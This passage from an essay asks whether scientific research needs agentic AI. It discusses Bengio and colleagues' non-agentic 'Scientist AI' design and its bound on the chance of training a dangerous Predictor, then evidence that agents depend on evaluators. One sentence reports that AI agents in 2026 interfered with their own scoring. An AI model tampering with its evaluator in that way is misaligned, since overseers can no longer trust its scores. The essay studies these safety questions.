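The method is less suited to research that pays off only after many steps. A telescope reveals nothing about the stars until it is finished, so a system that ranked only the next step would score the early work zero. It would have to compare whole projects, which requires predicting long chains of actions and obstacles. Expected information also measures how much an experiment would teach, not whether the answer is worth knowing.

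Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the theory further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their design centres on a Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. An Explainer acts as the generator, suggesting intermediate statements such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor acts as the evaluator, judging each one.

The Predictor's training data record most claims in the form "this source asserted X", so that the Predictor doesn't merely repeat what people say. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations appear as plain facts. The Predictor has to estimate whether X is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation for the assertion. Its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it, so it has no direct incentive to make the world more predictable or to please its users more.

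The 2026 paper proves a limit on the chance that training will nevertheless produce a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that do equally well on the training objective, before training favours any of them. $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share by accident. For example, if $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The researchers give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but they have not measured either for a real system. They also specify what the method for separating claims from facts must achieve, but do not supply a finished algorithm. Their accuracy results apply in the limit of unlimited data and computing.

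Even if it works, Scientist AI would still depend on evaluators that people built. Its facts come from measurements, proof checkers and programs, and it would extend their standards to new questions. This could help a great deal where a test exists but is slow, because a well-founded probability could replace many trials, but it would help much less where there is no agreed standard. The researchers limit their accuracy claims to statements that are definitely true or false, and record statements such as "red is the best colour" only as something a person said. Which of two research projects is more worthwhile may be closer to that example than to a question about a drug.

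When a task needs agency, Bengio and colleagues put it in a separate program, the Scaffold, which people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent set to install a software patch. The Predictor first estimates the likely benefits and harms of doing so.

Some choices can't be left to the Predictor, even in principle. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, but if the system predicts that the bank will survive, it may survive. Either prediction would then be accurate, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in this design the Scaffold makes the choice. It must follow criteria that people have written in advance, and those criteria must specify which outcomes are better.

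Scientist AI is therefore a serious reason to doubt that judging hypotheses and designing experiments require an agent, but it is still a research plan, not a working counterexample like AlphaFold.

### If agents need evaluators too

AI agents can plan, but they also do much worse without an evaluator. This further weakens the argument, which assumes that planning becomes necessary when there is no evaluator. The table sorts the evidence by type of system and by whether an evaluator was available.

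| | Usable evaluator | No usable evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic systems | Major successes, such as AlphaFold and FunSearch | Few serious attempts |
| Agents | Successes, such as reducing measurable failures in AI models | Mostly weak results on whole research projects |

If planning were the main thing missing from systems like AlphaFold, agents should do well even without good feedback (the bottom right cell). So far they mostly haven't. The evidence fits a simpler explanation, that current AI succeeds where it can get good feedback, whether or not it is an agent. If so, dependence on evaluators explains where AI succeeds but doesn't show that agency is needed anywhere.

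Surveys of research agents support this. Ding and colleagues examined nine systems that ran research in a closed loop, using each result to decide what to do next. In seven, the loop only reran experiments mechanically, and in another, nobody outside the project had checked the results. Only CAMEO, which searches for new materials by measuring real samples, had an externally validated test in its loop, and it predates agents built on language models.

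Bisht and colleagues cite a study of AI agents in science in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success. The scaffold, the software that turns the model into an agent, accounted for only 1.5%. This suggests that better planning software alone won't make up for a model's weaknesses, although a small difference between scaffolds doesn't mean that agents would do nearly as well without one. To make AI scientists more autonomous, Bisht and colleagues recommend, among other things, training them with scientific simulations as evaluators.

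Slow tests cause trouble for agents as well. *Beyond Fixed Representations* describes a long wait for results as mainly a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier choices led to success or failure. This is harder for an agent that makes hundreds of decisions before it gets a trial's result than for a system that makes one prediction.

This objection weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Planning may be necessary for open-ended research without being sufficient, just as a perfect checker is not sufficient for factoring. The failure of today's agents at such research doesn't show that planning is unnecessary, because they may plan badly, or they may also lack judgement or experience.

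Defenders of the argument can also reply that an agent, unlike a fixed predictor, can respond to a missing evaluator by running an experiment, collecting the measurements that a training set lacks, or writing a new score, as SAGA did for its molecules. This could move a problem from the right-hand column of the table to the left. The advantage might appear only over a long project, so a snapshot of current results would miss it. However, AI agents in 2026 have interfered with their own scoring, so giving an agent control of its evaluator can make the score less trustworthy.

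The reply is plausible, but most of the examples so far are as limited as SAGA. Drexler's point also applies here, because people can run the experiments and build the evaluators themselves, with non-agentic systems suggesting which ones.

A fairer test would give the same model to two teams working on a question that has no ready-made score. In one team, the model would only answer questions and propose experiments, and people would decide what to do. In the other, the model would run the project as an agent. Both teams would have the same budget for experiments, and independent experts would judge the results without knowing which team had produced them. If the agent's team did much better, that would be evidence that having the AI plan matters. If the teams did equally well, people could keep doing the planning, at least for projects of that length. AlphaFold's success and the recent failures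 of research agents are not substitutes for this comparison.
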